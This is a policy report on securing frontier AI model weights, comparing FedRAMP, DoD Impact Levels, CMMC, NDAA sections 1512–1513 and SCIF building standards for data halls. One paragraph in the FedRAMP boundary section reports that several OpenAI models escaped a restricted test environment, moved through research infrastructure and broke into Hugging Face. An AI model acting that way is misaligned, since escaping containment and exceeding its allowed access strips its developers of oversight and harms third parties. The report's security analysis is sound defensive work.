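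IL5's main added protection against theft is physical separation. At IL4, software alone may separate a military customer from a commercial one on the same server, and a skilled attacker could rent space on that server and look for a flaw in the software. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 5 (IL5)* notes that at IL5, software separation is enough between federal customers, but other customers must be on different hardware.

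The staffing rule at IL4 and IL5 applies to people with access to the data, and the "US persons" it allows include permanent residents as well as citizens. The rule does not specify how closely a company must supervise foreign engineers who give technical help without direct access, a gap that Microsoft's use of support engineers in China later exposed.

IL6 is a larger step. Every site must have infrastructure dedicated to classified information, so it no longer counts as commercial cloud, according to *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6* by the assessment firm Coalfire. Schellman, another assessor, notes that the current guide also gives the department the right to run its own penetration tests at this level. IL6 is also the lowest level at which myctrl.tools lists dual authorization for privileged commands.

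### Which frontier models are available at each level

The level depends more on whose cloud the model runs in than on the model itself. OpenAI lists the versions of ChatGPT and its API that it offers directly to agencies as FedRAMP Moderate. In AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate data centers for government work, OpenAI's API and its coding tool Codex reach FedRAMP High and IL5. The approval for OpenAI's GPT models there dates from June 25, 2026, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). AWS also says the software serving these models allows "zero operator access". If that works as described, it should protect both the weights and the agencies' prompts from insiders at Amazon.

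Under 20x, the frontier developers rank lower. As of November 3, 2026, ChatGPT had a pilot certification at Class C and Google's Gemini for Government had one at Class B, while Anthropic had started the process, Will reported. The first full Class C certification went to Perplexity, an AI search company. These grades understate what agencies can buy, since a developer's models may be available at a higher level through an older certification or a partner's cloud, as OpenAI's are.

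On May 1, 2026, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and covers networks at IL6 and IL7. The published scale ends at IL6, and the department uses "IL7" for more highly classified networks. The agreements record an intention to deploy, so they don't establish which model versions are authorized today. Anthropic was absent after a dispute with the department over restrictions on military use. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reported that other companies' models would replace Anthropic's Claude on the classified networks.

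So the weights of several frontier models either already sit in government-grade enclaves or soon will.

### The boundary follows the customer's data

FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a company to include in its boundary everything that is likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The company itself determines what that covers. In its definitions, FedRAMP (2026) limits federal customer data to what agencies and their users supply to the service, and says the term only ever means "data owned by federal agency customers". The weights of a commercial model belong to the developer, so they are not federal customer data.

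Some copies of the weights still fall inside the boundary, because a machine that answers an agency's questions handles the agency's prompts, and the rules cover everything on that machine. The encryption, logging and patching that protect the prompts also protect the weights. But the developer's training cluster, research storage and the machines that serve ordinary customers handle no agency data, so the developer can normally leave them out. Schellman interprets the rule the same way and adds that FedRAMP does not want companies to spend money hardening systems that cannot affect federal data.

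FedRAMP's incident rules also focus on agency data. If an intruder copied a new model's weights from a research cluster that no agency uses, the developer may have lost its most valuable asset to a foreign state, but it would not have to report the theft under FedRAMP because no agency's data was affected. The developer would probably have to report a theft from a machine inside the FedRAMP boundary, but only because an intruder with that much access could likely read agencies' prompts too.

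In August 2025, FedRAMP began prioritizing AI chat assistants. One of its criteria required that anything a model learned from training on a customer's data stay in the customer's environment unless the customer agreed otherwise (FedRAMP, 2025). This covers a model that an agency fine-tunes on its own files. The criteria do not address the security of the vendor's original weights, which is reasonable for a program meant to protect agencies, but it makes a FedRAMP certificate limited evidence that those weights are protected from theft.

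Serious security failures can occur outside the product that agencies use. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a restricted test environment, moved through parts of the company's research infrastructure, and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. ChatGPT had been on FedRAMP's list of certified services since January. OpenAI's preliminary account, as Nextgov reported it, does not describe any theft of weights. But a developer keeps its newest models on its research infrastructure, and the certification of a chat product gives little reason to think that an assessor has examined that infrastructure.

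One argument for a wider boundary is that the training cluster can affect the integrity of agencies' data, because if someone altered the weights there, the model could later give agencies wrong or harmful answers. The scope rule covers resources "likely" to have such an effect, and FedRAMP defines "likely" as a reasonable degree of probability in context. An assessor could perhaps persuade a cautious developer to include the pipeline that prepares weights for release. Even then, the assessment would concentrate on tampering, because a thief who copies the weights without changing them does not harm the agency's data.

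### One model in two places

Suppose a developer installs its latest model in an IL6 enclave for the military and sells the same model to the public from an ordinary commercial cluster. The two files are identical, but their protection is not:

| | Copy in the IL6 enclave | Copy in the commercial cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Network | The Secret network, with no ordinary internet access | Connected to the internet, because customers are there |
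| Staff with access | Cleared US citizens | Anyone the company authorizes |
| Hardware | Dedicated to classified work | The company's choice |
| Approval for an export | Two people, if myctrl.tools' mapping is right | The company's choice |
| Outside testing | The Defense Department may attack the system itself | The company's choice |

Copying a model into a classified enclave does not protect the original, which stays on the developer's own network with whatever protection it had before. A foreign intelligence service that wants the model would target a copy outside the enclave, or a checkpoint in the research cluster that produced the model, rather than the copy inside.

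Suppose, for illustration, that a capable state has a 1 percent chance per year of stealing the enclave copy and an independent 10 percent chance of stealing the commercial one. The chance that it gets at least one is 1 − (0.99 × 0.90), or 10.9 percent. Making the enclave perfectly secure lowers this to 10 percent, while halving the risk at the commercial cluster lowers it to about 6 percent. A real developer has many more than two copies, which makes the weaker ones matter even more. RAND lists FedRAMP High among its measures for SL4, but the benefit therefore depends on applying the standard everywhere the weights are, which FedRAMP certification does not require.

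The staffing rules have the same limitation. A foreign researcher barred from handling a military customer's data at IL5 can still work on the same model in the commercial cluster if the developer permits it. Developers may have good reasons to do so, since much AI talent comes from abroad. But a citizens-only enclave is weak evidence that a developer's weights are safe, because its staffing rules cover only the copy that the fewest people can reach.

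The main exception is a model that the military trains further on classified data inside the enclave. The resulting weights may reveal that data, so they would normally have to stay there, and no commercial copy would exist. A thief could get these weights only from the enclave, but might learn something about them from the commercial model the military started with.

### What a developer can reuse

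Authorization still leaves a developer better equipped to protect other copies of its weights. To get authorized, the company has to inventory its systems, trace its data flows, learn to patch in days and produce evidence that an outsider will accept. Few fast-growing companies do all of this unprompted. Engineers who build a hardened serving system for agencies can install the same system in the commercial cluster, and much of the cost is in the first build. The company can also reuse the evidence. OpenAI says that agencies can use its FedRAMP package "without starting from scratch", and a bank or foreign government worried about the same risks would want much of the same material.

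Developers also have a commercial incentive to maintain security, at least on the machines inside the boundary, because they can lose their certification and federal customers if it slips there.

How far the benefits spread will depend on cost. FedRAMP's pilot proposal says that 20x Class D will require considerable extra investment to meet government-specific needs, and predicts that few commercial services will invest fully. A developer under pressure to release models quickly has good reason to build the expensive version once, for the customers who insist on it, and run everything else more cheaply. Measures that cost little at scale, such as automatic configuration checks and better logs, are probably the most likely to spread, while dedicated buildings and cleared staff probably won't.

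A developer that wanted to go further could draw a second boundary around every system that holds usable weights, including the training cluster, apply the FedRAMP High requirements to all of it, and even hire the same assessor. FedRAMP would not necessarily certify the result. A company may describe systems outside its cloud service in a supplement to its package, but FedRAMP requires it to mark them clearly as uncertified. A law or regulation could instead apply the requirements to data centers because of the weights they hold, as a 2025 export rule did by using FedRAMP High as a benchmark. Without such a rule, only an executive of the company that wants to release the model could decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

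## Controlled unclassified information and the CMMC program

The Defense Department imposes security rules on companies that handle controlled unclassified information (CUI) by writing the rules into their contracts. These rules are stricter than ordinary commercial practice but much lighter than those for classified work. The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program to check that contractors follow the CUI rules. In December 2025, Congress told the department to write security rules for AI, including model weights, and to build them partly on CMMC. Seven months later, the department suspended the program's outside audits.

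### How the duties reach a company

The main contract clause is DFARS 252.204-7012, part of the Defense Department's supplement to the federal purchasing rules. A contractor that accepts it must:

- meet the requirements of NIST SP 800-171 on its own systems that handle CUI;
- choose cloud providers that meet FedRAMP Moderate or an equivalent standard, if it stores CUI in a cloud;
- report a cyber incident that affects the information within 72 hours, and preserve images of the affected machines for 90 days;
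- put the same clause into subcontracts that involve CUI, so that the duties also bind its suppliers and their suppliers.

A contractor that doesn't comply risks civil and criminal penalties, particularly under the False Claims Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). That law lets the government recover money from companies that lied to get paid, so a contractor that makes a false statement about its security can owe the government money in addition to losing the contract.

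The clause applies to model weights only if they count as CUI. The Department of War limits CUI to information that the government, or a company acting on its behalf, creates or possesses. Weights that a company trains with its own money for its own products don't qualify. If the company fine-tunes the model on CUI under a defense contract, it should probably treat the new weights as CUI, but the original weights still don't qualify.

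### What the two standards require

The Defense Department still uses Revision 2 of SP 800-171, which has 110 requirements in 14 groups. NIST derived most of them from the moderate baseline of SP 800-53, leaving out controls that don't protect confidentiality or that only a federal agency would need. A contractor must limit access to authorized users, keep logs, scan for vulnerabilities, screen staff, control removable drives and refuse network connections by default. These measures are sensible for protecting stored weights, but they are weaker than the high baseline, which also requires penetration testing, for example.

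Revision 3 leaves some values blank, as SP 800-53 does, but the Defense Department has already published its own. A proposed government-wide purchasing rule would make Revision 3 mandatory, according to Law360's *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*.

SP 800-172 adds requirements for information that advanced persistent threats are likely to target. It assumes that such attackers will sometimes get in, so it aims to limit damage and aid recovery as well as keep intruders out. CMMC uses 24 of the 2021 edition's 35 requirements, including a round-the-clock security operations center, an incident team that can deploy within 24 hours, yearly penetration tests, searches for intruders already inside the network, and isolation of sensitive systems.

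The first requirement in SP 800-172, dual authorization for critical or sensitive operations, is not among the 24 that CMMC uses. Therefore, even the program's highest level, like the high baseline, does not require dual authorization.

### The three levels and their assessors

For years the government mostly relied on contractors to report their own compliance. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, reports that the department's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022 and found all ten in violation of the NIST standards. The department responded with CMMC, which adds few security requirements of its own below Level 3 and mainly changes who checks the existing ones.

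| Level | Information | Requirements | Assessor in the original plan | During the suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information: nonpublic information from ordinary government contracts | 15 basic measures | The company, every year | No change |
| 2 | CUI | The 110 in SP 800-171 | The company or, for many contracts, an accredited outside firm, every three years | Contracts may require only self-assessment |
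| 3 | CUI in high-priority programs that sophisticated attackers target | The same 110, plus 24 from SP 800-172 | A Defense Department team, every three years | Contracts may not require it |

An outside assessor at Level 2 reads policies and technical records, interviews employees and tests selected measures. At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies.

### How the scoring works

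Under the program's rule, 32 CFR part 170, a company assessed at Level 2 starts with 110 points and loses five, three or one for each requirement it misses, depending on how much the omission weakens its security. Because many requirements are worth more than one point, the score can fall as low as −203.

Suppose a contractor misses five requirements:

| Missed requirement | Points lost |
|---|---|
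| It does not scan its systems for vulnerabilities | 5 |
| It requires a second login factor only for remote and privileged users | 3 |
| It gives accounts more access than people need | 3 |
| It does not separate duties between employees | 1 |
| It does not control where CUI may flow | 1 |

The contractor loses 13 points and scores 97. A conditional pass requires at least 88 points, and every unmet requirement must be worth one point, with a narrow exception for encryption. This contractor fails because the first three gaps are worth more than one point each. Once it fixes those three, its score rises to 108, and it gets a conditional pass with 180 days to fix the rest.

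The point values suit model weights less well than they suit an ordinary contractor, whose most likely problems are stolen passwords and unpatched software. Separation of duties and control of information flows are among the most useful protections against an insider trying to export a weights file, but each is worth one point, the same as locking idle screens. A developer could leave both undone for six months and still hold a conditional pass. A version of CMMC for weights would need its own point values, or a short list of requirements that a company may never postpone.

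### Why the Pentagon suspended the audits

The department planned to introduce CMMC in four phases. Phase I began on November 10, 2025, and relies on self-assessment. Phase II would have added the outside audits a year later, followed by the government's Level 3 assessments in 2027 and full coverage in 2028. On July 13, 2026, the department suspended Phase II with immediate effect (Stone, 2026, *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*, Reuters). It told contracting officers to remove the outside audits and Level 3 assessments from current contracts and solicitations. Contractors must still follow SP 800-171, and the department can still carry out selected assessments itself.

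Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses, and a shortage of assessors (the official account is Lopez (2026), *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*). Assessors were in short supply in late 2025, when the whole program had 92 approved assessment firms and 633 certified assessors by CSIS's count.

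The argument from cost is weaker. The Pentagon estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first outside assessment, including roughly $31,000 for the assessor. The Small Business Administration's estimate of total costs reaches $594,000, but much of the difference pays for security that contractors handling CUI have been required to have since 2017. Canceling an audit saves the security spending only for companies that were not complying. Contractors' comments partly support this. According to *CMMC Pause*, an account of press reports by the security firm Hive Systems, the department's internal summaries of 997 responses show that many companies complained about software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty over what they had to protect, and some also named the price of the audit.

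Self-assessment has not become more trustworthy in the meantime. Poireault (2026) reported in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* that contractors' scores were at a record high in August 2026, but the contractors themselves doubted their accuracy.

Davies's more fundamental criticism is that an assessment only records how secure a company was on one day. Harper (2026) reported in September, in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, that the department wants to move toward continuous checks. This makes sense for AI developers, who may replace both their models and their clusters several times in the three years between assessments.

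By late October a task force had set out short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). They include clearer marking of CUI, credit for work done under other security frameworks, a move to Revision 3 and a narrower restart of Phase II. Hive Systems noted on October 30 that these were still only options and that the department had set no new date. The original start date of November 10 has since passed. Officials also declined to rule out cancellation when they announced the pause, according to Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*.

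### What Congress ordered for AI

Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, is the closest American law has come to a security standard for AI weights. It requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a cybersecurity and physical security framework for "covered" AI, and then to make contractors follow it by amending the purchasing rules or by similar means.

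*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), archived in AGORA, defines covered AI as a system that the department acquires and "all associated components involved in the development and deployment lifecycle". It lists source code, model weights, details of methods and algorithms, training data and the software used to evaluate the model. The requirements would apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such a system under an agreement with the department.

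This definition goes further than the CUI rules or FedRAMP because it applies to the model rather than the government's data. If the department acquires a model, the developer's own copy of the weights seems to count as an associated component, even on a cluster that has never held military data. The framework could protect the commercial and research copies that a FedRAMP boundary normally leaves out. It is less clear whether the department "acquires" a model when it only pays to query it. A narrow reading would exclude much of what frontier developers sell.

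The framework must cover these risks:

- risks to and from the department's workforce, including insider threats;
- supply chain risks, such as counterfeit parts and poisoned training data;
- tampering with AI systems;
- unintended exposure or theft of AI systems or data.

It must also cover staff training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Security should be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would do to national security or foreign policy, with priority given to the most capable systems. The strictest requirements for these systems must give protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", the government's category for its classified, intelligence and key military systems. That level of protection is far higher than anything SP 800-171 requires.

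Congress also told the Secretary to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment. The act doesn't define how much delay is acceptable. Developers could use this provision to oppose expensive measures such as isolated training clusters, but it gives them little reason to oppose cheap ones such as two-person approval for exporting weights.

The framework is supposed to extend existing Defense Department programs as far as feasible, and the act names CMMC as one of them. The suspension doesn't cancel this instruction, and the department could still build on SP 800-171, which remains in force. But the department now has to add demanding AI requirements to a program it is trying to loosen, and it has paused the independent assessments that would have checked compliance.

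Section 1513 set a deadline of June 16, 2026, for a progress update to Congress but none for the framework itself, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). The firm notes that CMMC also began with a defense authorization act, for fiscal year 2020, and took years to take effect. If a framework for AI took as long, developers would have replaced their current models many times before it arrived.

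Section 1512 concerns the department's own use of AI. It gave the department 180 days to adopt a security policy covering threats such as model tampering, model extraction (rebuilding a model from its answers) and serialization attacks (hiding malicious code in a saved model file). It also required a report to the armed services committees by August 31, 2026. The report had to assess current practice, identify gaps, examine the risks of models from countries of concern and list any new legal powers the department needs, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). Neither section requires the department to publish what it tells Congress.

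### How well the program would work as a middle tier

The most useful rule to borrow is that duties pass down to suppliers. A developer may rent a cluster from a cloud company, which hires another firm to replace failed drives, and a thief needs only one of these companies to be careless. A contract clause on weights could bind every company whose staff or machines can reach a usable copy. It might work better than the CUI version, because a developer should find it much easier to identify its weights files than contractors find it to identify CUI. Contractors often can't tell which documents are CUI because government offices mark them inconsistently, and large contractors respond by demanding CMMC Level 2 from small suppliers that don't need it.

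The objections that stopped Phase II are also much weaker for frontier developers. Even the $594,000 estimate is about 0.6 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run, although securing a large training cluster would cost far more than securing a small machine shop. A shortage of assessors need not delay the work, because there are few enough frontier developers for one government team to assess them all. That team would need people who understand accelerator clusters, and the program has had little reason to train them.

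The limited coverage is harder to fix. CUI duties apply only to government information, and section 1513 applies only when the Defense Department makes a purchase. A developer with no defense contract would have no duties under either, however capable its models were. A new model would also not be covered until the department acquired it, although a rival state may most want to steal it in the months before release.

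Even with full coverage, Level 2 would be too weak for frontier weights. RAND lists the CUI rules among its measures for SL3, roughly the level that OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly already reached. A developer that has applied the high baseline to all its copies would gain little from Level 2 beyond the supplier and reporting rules. Level 3 would add more, particularly the government assessors and the searches for hidden intruders. Level 2 is better suited to other companies, such as firms that maintain the developer's servers or smaller AI companies whose models are worth less to a foreign state.

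## Secure facility (SCIF) standards applied to AI data centers

The CUI rules contain only a few requirements for the building that houses the computers, while the government's rules for buildings that hold sensitive compartmented information (SCI) are far more detailed. RAND's SL5 calls for protection equivalent to the SCI rules, so they are a natural starting point for a data center that holds frontier weights. But they are mostly suited to places where people read and discuss secrets, and fit less well in an AI data center, which is more like a factory.

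The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), a directive usually called ICD 705, allows people to process, store, use or discuss sensitive compartmented information (SCI) only in a SCIF, a room or building that an official has accredited for the purpose. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the building details.

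The 2021 specification is still in force, but probably not for long. In January 2025, the Director of National Intelligence ordered all SCIFs in the United States to meet the ICD 705 requirements by the end of 2028, according to the Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026). In May 2026, the center withdrew the requirement for compliance plans that contractors had built around that date. *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, adds that a revised version is coming and that existing SCIFs may have to meet it. A developer that builds to the current text should therefore expect to alter the building later.

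### How a building becomes a SCIF

Planning for a SCIF starts before anyone designs the building. The accrediting official, who decides whether to approve the SCIF, and the site security manager, who oversees the project, assess threats to the location, including who occupies neighboring buildings. They should agree on security plans before the company orders materials or signs contracts. The center also warns that manufacturers' claims about prefabricated SCIFs "may not be accurate", which matters to companies that assemble data centers from ready-made modules.

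"Security in depth" means outer layers of protection that make guards more likely to detect an intruder before he reaches the SCIF. A fenced compound with a controlled gate can count, as can a building with its own access controls and alarms. If the accrediting official accepts these layers, the SCIF may have a lighter wall and a longer alarm response time.

A SCIF's perimeter must be a continuous barrier on all six sides. The suggested standard wall has three layers of ⅝-inch wallboard and is filled with sound insulation. Builders must finish it from the true floor to the true ceiling, leaving no hidden gap above the ceiling tiles. A SCIF that keeps classified material out in the open and has no outer layers of security also needs steel mesh or plywood in the wall, though existing brick or concrete can serve instead. Floors and ceilings must be as strong and soundproof as the walls.

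The standard SCIF wall is rated Sound Group 3, which means roughly that people outside cannot make out normal speech. Doors must meet the sound requirements too, except in areas where nobody may discuss secrets.

**Doors and windows.** A SCIF has one primary door, with an approved deadbolt, a combination lock and an access control device. Emergency exits have alarms that stay on around the clock. A data center also needs a wide door for delivering racks. The specification allows roll-up doors if they are at least 18-gauge steel and have interior deadbolts on the left and right. Designers should avoid windows if they can.

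As few pipes, ducts and cables as possible should cross the SCIF's perimeter. A vent or duct opening larger than 96 square inches needs fixed bars or a grille, unless it is less than six inches across in one direction. Metal pipes can carry electrical signals out of the building, so they may need grounding or an insulating section. Electrical power should enter at a single point, and pipes and cables that serve other areas need special approval to run through the SCIF.

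**Alarms.** The alarm system must protect the SCIF whenever nobody is inside, and the permitted response time depends on how staff store the secrets:

| Storage | What it means | Longest response time |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Staff lock everything in approved safes when they leave | 15 minutes |
| Open, with security in depth | Material stays out, but there are outer layers of security | 15 minutes |
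| Open, without security in depth | Material stays out, and the SCIF's own perimeter is the only barrier | 5 minutes |

If the alarm fails, people with access to SCI must occupy the SCIF, or guards must watch the outside, until someone repairs it.

**TEMPEST** measures prevent leaks through electromagnetic and other emissions. A government-certified specialist reviews the plans and recommends what the building needs. The specialist orders shielding only when radio signals from the equipment would still be too strong at the edge of the "inspectable space", roughly the area in which the owner could find and remove a listener. A remote site with a wide fence may therefore need less shielding than an office in a shared tower. The coming revision may be stricter. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) listed conductive enclosures, shielded cables and power-line filters among the measures it expected,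 and warned in Mondaq's *Leasing SCIF Space* that many existing SCIFs would need a complete rebuild.

**Construction security.** A spy working on the building site can hide a device in a wall that nobody will open for years. The official must therefore approve a construction security plan before the owner awards the contract. The plan may include identity checks, random searches and vehicle inspections. American companies should do the work, preferably with US citizens, and the official must approve extra precautions for any workers who are not.

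The head of an intelligence agency, or an official acting for the head, decides whether to accredit a finished SCIF. If the building departs from the standard, someone other than the accrediting official must decide whether to grant a waiver. This rule is sensible because it prevents an official under pressure to open a building from excusing its defects alone. Cushman & Wakefield estimates that the whole process, from planning to accreditation, takes 12 to 24 months or longer.

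### A 100-megawatt hall

Suppose a developer wants to protect one hall whose computing equipment uses 100 megawatts. If each rack holds 72 accelerators and uses 125 kilowatts, the hall has 800 racks and 57,600 accelerators. At 55 square feet per rack, including the aisles, it covers 44,000 square feet. Because the machines use the weights around the clock, the developer can't lock the weights in a safe overnight, so the hall has to meet the rules for open storage.

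A SCIF costs about $350 to $1,000 per square foot on average, according to Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*. At that rate, this hall would cost $15 million to $44 million. Shielding it would cost more, because those figures are for buildings with less power and cooling. But if each rack costs $3 million, the racks alone cost $2.4 billion, and even $88 million, twice the upper estimate for the hall, would be less than 4 percent of that. Delays and daily access are probably bigger obstacles than the cost of construction.

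The developer can make both easier by keeping the perimeter small. A reasonable division would be:

| Equipment | Place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators and their servers | Inside | They hold decrypted weights while they run |
| Storage for weights and checkpoints | Inside | It holds complete copies of the file |
| Switches and cables that carry unencrypted weights | Inside | A tap on one could yield the file |
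| Devices that store encryption keys | Inside | A key makes a stolen encrypted copy usable |
| Heat exchangers and pumps for the racks' coolant | Inside | They keep outside crews away from the racks |
| Chillers and cooling towers | Outside | They handle only heat and water |
| Generators and the main substation | Outside | They hold no data |

The equipment outside still needs a fence and guards, because a saboteur could shut down the data hall by wrecking the chillers. But the mechanics who service that equipment would not need access to the machines that hold the weights.

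Removing 100 megawatts of heat with water that warms by 10°C takes about 2,400 liters per second. If the water moves at three meters per second, the incoming pipes need a total cross-section of about 1,230 square inches, nearly 13 times the limit for an unbarred duct, and the outgoing pipes need the same. The limit applies to vents and ducts, and nobody can crawl through a full water pipe, but the accrediting official would have to decide how to treat a large pipe drained for repairs. Using thirteen smaller pipes in each direction would avoid that problem but leave 26 holes to seal and inspect.

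Under the specification, power should enter at a single point, but data centers often have two independent feeds so that one failure doesn't stop the machines. Because the wording is "should", an official could probably accept two. Filtering is a harder problem. At 480 volts, delivering 100 megawatts takes about 120,000 amperes, and every circuit that crosses the wall might need a filter. At 13,800 volts, it takes only about 4,200 amperes, but the transformers then have to be inside the wall, and repair workers have to come inside to reach them.

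Optical fiber doesn't conduct electricity, so it avoids the leaks that metal cables can cause. It is also the fastest way for a weights file to leave the facility. Walls can't stop data from leaving over an approved cable, so encryption and limits on outgoing data have to protect that route. The control cables to the chillers and generators need the same attention because they also connect the inside to the outside.

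If 5 percent of the accelerators need hands-on work each year, technicians will make 2,880 repairs, or about eight a day, not counting drive and pump replacements. The hall would need its own crew of vetted technicians, since escorting unvetted ones for that many repairs would take up much of the security staff's time. Broken storage drives should never leave intact.

### Which rules matter for a weights file

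The rules against eavesdropping on speech protect research secrets but do almost nothing to protect the weights, because two terabytes of data is too much to convey in speech. Overhearing a short conversation about a new training method could save a competitor months of work, and such conversations usually take place in offices or meeting rooms. The developer could therefore ban sensitive discussions in the data hall, which would relax the sound requirements there, and spend the savings on the rooms where researchers talk.

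TEMPEST measures are also useful, but mainly for protecting small secrets such as encryption keys. If equipment leaked 1,000 usable bits per second, a listener would need about 500 years to collect two terabytes of weights. Even at a million bits per second, it would take six months of perfect reception. But a listener could collect a 256-bit encryption key in less than five minutes at one bit per second, and a spy who had already stolen an encrypted copy of the weights could then decrypt it. The machines that store keys should therefore be shielded first. Accelerators that decrypt the weights themselves also hold keys, which is the best argument for shielding whole racks.

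Alarm response times matter for only some kinds of theft. Copying two terabytes to a portable drive at one gigabyte per second takes 33 minutes, so guards who arrived within 15 minutes could interrupt it. A thief who pulled the drives out of a storage server could be gone before they arrived, and only encryption would make those drives useless to him. An insider with permission to be in the hall would not set off the alarm.

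The SCIF rules most valuable for protecting weights cover the perimeter and the construction site. With a continuous wall and few doors, anyone carrying drives out has to pass a guard, and strangers can't reach the cables and storage. Construction security is the hardest measure to add later, because a developer whose data hall was built by an unvetted crew cannot easily prove that the walls contain no hidden devices.

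### How the SL5 draft adapts the rules

The SL5 task force has adapted the SCIF rules for AI developers. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), divides a site into Red Zones and Black Zones. Any system with a network path to protected models or secrets must be in a Red Zone, and Black Zones have no such path. The rules therefore cover offices as well as data centers. A researcher in San Francisco whose computer connects to the protected network must work in a Red Zone, even if the weights are in Texas.

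The draft is stricter than the government's specification on most of the subjects below, but looser on who accredits the site:

| Subject | Government specification | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | Avoid where possible | None, unless safety codes require them |
| Entrances | A vestibule where practical | Interlocking double doors at every entrance and exit |
| Shielding | A specialist decides | Every Red Zone, plus shielded racks for systems that process protected models |
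| Alarm response, open storage | 5 minutes, or 15 with security in depth | 5 minutes |
| People who may enter alone or unescorted | Depends on clearance and admission to the compartment | Only staff at the company's highest vetting level, always in pairs |
| Accreditor | An intelligence agency's official | The company's chief security officer or site security manager |

The shielded racks would be the hardest of these to install. They must meet NSA 94-106, one of the two documents that SCIF designers cite most, according to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*. Almost every rack in the example hall would process a protected model. If each needs at least four openings, for incoming coolant, outgoing coolant, power and fiber, the hall has at least 3,200 openings that could leak. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether racks need the full NSA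 specification or a weaker version, whether to isolate the weights by rack, room or building, or how to separate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share.

The draft lets a developer choose a subset of ICD 705 based on the threats it wants to guard against. A company worried only about theft of weights and keys would need fewer of the rules than one that also wanted to stop sabotage and protect its research methods. This is the right approach, but the draft then specifies Sound Group 3 or 4 for Red Zones generally. A later version could apply the sound rules to research offices and exempt halls where nobody discusses secrets.

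The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Given Cushman & Wakefield's estimate for an ordinary SCIF, a developer could meet that target only if it had already built the hall.

### Whether a company can accredit itself

Under ICD 705, a facility can be accredited only if people handle SCI there. A data hall that holds only commercial weights doesn't qualify, however closely it follows the specification, so the SL5 draft assigns accreditation to the company's chief security officer or site security manager.

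Under the government's rules, the site security manager makes sure the builders follow the standard, the accrediting official checks the result, and a third person decides on waivers. The draft would let the site security manager approve his own work, which removes more independence than it may appear to. A chief security officer is a better choice, but still works for an executive who wants the data hall to open on time.

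Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Self-certification probably provides some, because an honest officer with a detailed checklist will find defects that a hurried builder missed. But it gives outsiders much less reason to trust the result, especially when a defect is expensive to fix.

Intelligence agencies accredit their own SCIFs, so government accreditation isn't fully independent either. But an agency that accredits a contractor's building doesn't lose revenue if the building opens late. A developer could copy part of this arrangement by hiring an outside inspector and giving its board, instead of the security officer, the power to grant waivers. A government inspector would be better, but Congress or an agency would have to create that role.

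### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

The weights of at least one frontier model have already gone to a classified government site. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, announced that it would run OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer and move the machine to a classified network. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* said the company would install o1 or another o-series model, and the model it installed was o3.

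The weights arrived in May 2025. In the Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, Keating (2026) reported that OpenAI's representatives brought them in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. The laboratory's announcements confirm the installation but don't describe the delivery.

The date of the network move is less certain. On May 8, the laboratory wrote in *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025) that the machine was moving to a classified network. On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 and had moved "earlier this year". Keating dates the move to August and writes that researchers first used the system for a wide range of science. If Keating is right, the weights may have spent up to three months on the machine before it joined the classified network.

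The briefcases show that physical delivery is practical for a file of this size, which avoids opening a network connection into the site. But the case is a limited model for a commercial hall. The announcements describe a classified network, but it is unclear from them whether the room is an accredited SCIF. Venado has 2,560 accelerators, less than a twentieth of the number in the example hall, although the computer room it shares with five other supercomputers also covers 44,000 square feet. OpenAI also still had its own copies of o3 elsewhere.

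Keating reports that the move also cut off a number of the laboratory's ongoing scientific projects, which was one big reason it planned two new supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less classified work. A developer that put its main training hall behind a similar barrier would likewise have to choose between moving its researchers inside and building a second cluster for the work that stayed outside.

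## Isolated networks and limits on outgoing data

Walls and guards make it hard to carry a drive out of a data hall, but a weights file can also leave over an approved cable. Governments face the same problem with classified networks, so they keep them apart from the internet and control the few places where data can cross. An AI developer can buy or imitate most of the equipment they use. The large size of a weights file also gives the developer an advantage that few keepers of government secrets have.

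### How governments separate networks

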